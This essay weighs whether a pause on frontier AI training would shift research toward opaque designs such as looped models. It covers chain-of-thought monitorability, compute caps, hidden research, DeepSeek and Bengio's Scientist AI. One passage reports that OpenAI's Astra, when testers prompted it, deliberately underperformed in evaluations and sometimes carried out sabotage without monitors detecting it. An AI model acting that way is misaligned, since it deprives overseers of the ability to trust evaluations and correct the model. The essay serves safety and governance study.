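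Engineers can compare designs by their opaque serial depth, the longest chain of consecutive computations a model can carry out without producing anything readable. This requires no theory of what a model is thinking. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from September 2026, quotes an estimate that GPT-3 performs about 400 such steps for each fragment of text it writes. One proposed definition counts a model as still relying on text if it never takes more than 100,000 steps between readable words, which would allow about 250 passes through a network like GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute objects that such a high limit proves almost nothing, and that a useful one would have to be very low.

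### Readability is falling without a pause

In September 2026, with no halt to scaling in force, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose design includes some looping. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power, an advantage for companies whose customers complain about their AI bills. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the first press report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

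Jakub Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

The model card for OpenAI's Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

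These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good news, but a low number of flags is weaker evidence of alignment when the model is harder to monitor.

OpenAI acknowledged in November that models' reasoning has become less readable as the models have improved, and this will probably continue. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to degrade further. He also thinks AI could produce a great many new pretraining methods as early as 2027, and doubts that progress on monitoring would keep up. Critics who oppose a pause on these grounds therefore have to show that it would make readability fall faster than it is already falling.

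Korbak and colleagues describe several ways written reasoning could become less informative. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, adds that a model could do more computation before it writes the next word. He argues that reusing layers allows this, though it doesn't itself hide a chain of thought, and that building a larger model has the same effect. The table covers whether a halt to the largest training runs would prevent each of these changes.

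| What makes written reasoning less informative | Would a halt to the largest training runs prevent it? |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, so that the text drifts away from ordinary language | Partly, if the limit covers post-training as well as pretraining |
| Training the reasoning text itself, for example to be shorter or less offensive | No, because this needs little compute |
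| Training final answers to look good, which can also affect the text that leads up to them | No |
| Larger models that can do more before writing anything | Yes |
| Designs that loop, or reason in numerical states | No, and it might encourage them |

A halt would thus remove or weaken two causes of the decline and might strengthen a third. The net effect depends on how far looping can go, which is uncertain. *How concerned should we be*, whose author had not read most of the papers, includes an AI-written summary of the research. According to this summary, one experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters runs up to 64 loops, but the largest published looped model, with 20 billion, uses only two. If many loops don't help large models, a cap would give developers little reason to add them.

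Estimates of how much extra layers increase hidden reasoning also vary widely. In experiments cited in the same post, a 1.3-fold increase in layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could complete without writing anything. At that rate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long, so a depth "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's could still make a large difference. But another estimate in the post is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage test. The experiments had several confounding factors, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

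Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, warns that a developer might train a looped model to use many loops, allow it only a few at first, and raise the number later. A limit on training compute wouldn't prevent the increase. The problem matters especially during a pause, because adding loops would be one of the few quick ways to improve existing models if developers could no longer train bigger ones. Developers could also let existing models write longer chains of thought, which would keep more of the reasoning readable, and a halt to training would free plenty of chips for this.

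### Research that inspectors can't see

Frontier training runs are hard to hide, but research into better methods is often easier to hide because it can need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to pretrain two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each method. (Barnett works at MIRI and is not Matthew Barnett, the critic of long pauses.) A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the methods. A quarter needed almost no computation, though some of those needed many chips at once for a short test. The team that invented the transformer trained all its models on one machine with eight 2017-era chips.

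Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes a cluster of eight H100s as "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. The MIRI draft treaty would allow clusters twice that size outside monitored facilities.

Barnett's figures may understate how hard research would be under a cap. He counts only the experiments in published papers, not most of the failures that came before them. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the scale of training. The compute used for new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median method in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, so a strict cap would block more research then than it would have in the past. On the other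 hand, researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, and Barnett expects them to use fewer if chips are scarce. He also leaves out post-training, a major source of recent progress.

The 2023 letter, PauseAI's training limit and the hardwired pause on training-capable chips mainly restrict compute, so anyone could keep looking for better methods on a small number of chips. The MIRI treaty also restricts research. Scher explains that a halt needs both kinds of restriction, because under chip controls alone, progress would continue through better methods and data.

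A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of rule could affect redirection. Let s be the share of today's frontier research effort that goes to approaches needing little compute, and m the share of the remaining effort that moves to them once a cap is in place. The cap raises the effort on those approaches from s to

s + m(1 − s)

If s is 10 percent and m is 30 percent, effort on low-compute approaches rises from 10 to 37 percent of today's total. If governments make the research illegal, Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Low-compute approaches would then receive no more effort than they do today, even if everyone who broke the law worked on them. A ban would therefore reduce redirected research but make what remained harder to see.

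Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. For secret projects, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective. Governments could pay informants, as the US financial regulator does by giving them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Frontier research still depends on thousands or tens of thousands of skilled people, and some of them would report secret work. At companies that openly do related work, AI tools could scan code for forbidden experiments, and full-time inspectors could work on site, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

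Scher's other promising idea is to catch new methods when someone tries to scale them up. Someone who found a better method on eight hidden chips would usually want a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors reviewed the code of every training run on monitored clusters, they could refuse any that used an unfamiliar method. This would work for a better way of training large language models, but not for an approach that needed little compute even at full scale, which is what people who expect a brain-like algorithm have in mind. Scher expects poorly funded rule-breakers to progress either slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all.

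He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and thinks it would get worse if AI systems could do research unaided, because a covert project would then need chips but no staff who might reveal it. He also warns that governments could misuse several of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

American export controls are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether limiting computing power redirects AI research. Since October 2022 they have restricted Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made to comply with the first rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money.

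DeepSeek responded by making the same approach more efficient. V3 is a transformer that learned by predicting text, like its American rivals. Its engineers used a design in which only a small part of the network works on each fragment of text, compressed the memory the model needs while reading, did much of the arithmetic at lower precision, and wrote software to make up for the slow connections between chips. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods that Peter Barnett catalogued for V3, although he cautions that companies are more likely to cite their own work. Outside estimates put the training run at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of PauseAI's limit.

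The reasoning also stayed readable. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that shows users its chain of thought. A preliminary version, trained by rewarding correct answers, mixed languages and was hard to follow, much as Korbak and colleagues feared. Though short of chips, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language and accepted slightly worse performance, presumably because its customers valued readability. It also published its methods and model weights, which made its research easier for outsiders to see.

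This counts against the simple claim that scarcity alone drives developers away from language models. But export controls differ from a pause. DeepSeek could still train large models, and it was catching up with competitors who had already shown that the approach worked, so copying a proven method efficiently was the obvious choice. Under a global cap, nobody could use that method at a larger scale, and there would be no leader to follow.

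Later developments are harder to interpret. Chinese developers have experimented with looped models, possibly because chips are scarce. ByteDance's Ouro, for example, runs its input through the same layers four times. But OpenAI, which has far more hardware, adopted looping in its strongest model. Companies want more capability from each chip however many they own, so a cap would strengthen an incentive that already exists, though it is unclear by how much.

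### A halt that favours readable designs

A halt could also move research toward more legible AI. That was an aim of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which criticised "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Supporters can argue that competition holds such work back, because a company that insists on readable reasoning may lose customers to a competitor that saves money by giving it up. If all companies stopped racing at once, each would lose less by insisting on readability.

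Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the best-known attempt at a safer design. He and his colleagues proposed it in February 2025, and that June he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. A Scientist AI would try to explain what it observes rather than pursue goals in the world as agents do. One part would propose theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer to avoid overconfidence. People could use it for scientific research or as a guard on other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the agent's operators could block any action above a set level of risk.

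Scientist AI, the design proposed by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is meant to be readable because it gives people explanations to examine, and safer because it has no goals of its own. Nobody yet has a version that competes with frontier models. A pause could help it catch up, but a tight compute cap could also hold it back, since Bengio and his colleagues expect its estimates to improve with more compute. Other readable designs also need a lot of compute. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most of the internal connections were zero, which made it easier to trace how the models produced their answers. These models needed far more compute than ordinary ones of the same ability. Because readable designs often need more compute, a cap would tend to favor less readable ones.

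The condition for lifting a pause could change that incentive. If a pause ended on a fixed date, companies would have no special reason to work on readability. Pachocki proposes limits that developers would not cross until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Under that rule, companies could return to building stronger models only by making them easier to inspect. Design rules could also help. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh monitorability when they choose an architecture, and return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes harder to follow during training. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, which Kokotajlo says needs technical specifications as well as political will.

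### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence on readable reasoning would come from regular measurements that began before a pause. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including unreleased prototypes, and to have outside experts check the figures. It counts a model as near-frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would also compare what a model can do without a chain of thought with what it can do overall. If capability without a chain of thought began to grow faster relative to overall capability after a cap took effect, that would support the claim that a cap redirects research to less legible AI. If the ratio followed its earlier trend, any decline in readability would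 probably have other causes.

Redwood Research also asks companies to reveal roughly how much research compute and how many researchers they devote to architectures that could hide more reasoning. These figures would show a shift towards less readable AI before anyone had finished a model. Researchers would also need to track spending on interpretable designs to detect the opposite shift.

Whether chip scarcity pushes research towards hidden reasoning can be studied without a pause, because developers already differ greatly in how many chips they have and anyone can calculate the serial depth of an openly published model. If it does, models from developers with fewer chips should be deeper or more heavily looped than equally capable models from developers with more. DeepSeek's early models don't fit that pattern, but they come from only one company.

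Whether frontier research would stay visible to inspectors depends on whether discoveries made on a few chips also work at scale. Researchers could test this by giving several teams eight H100s each for a year, then trying the teams' best methods in much larger training runs. If most of the methods failed, anyone advancing the frontier would still need large clusters, which inspectors could find. If most worked, a cap on compute alone would leave much of the important research hidden. The teams would also need to include some that had abandoned language models, because inspectors would be least likely to notice a new paradigm that needed very little compute.
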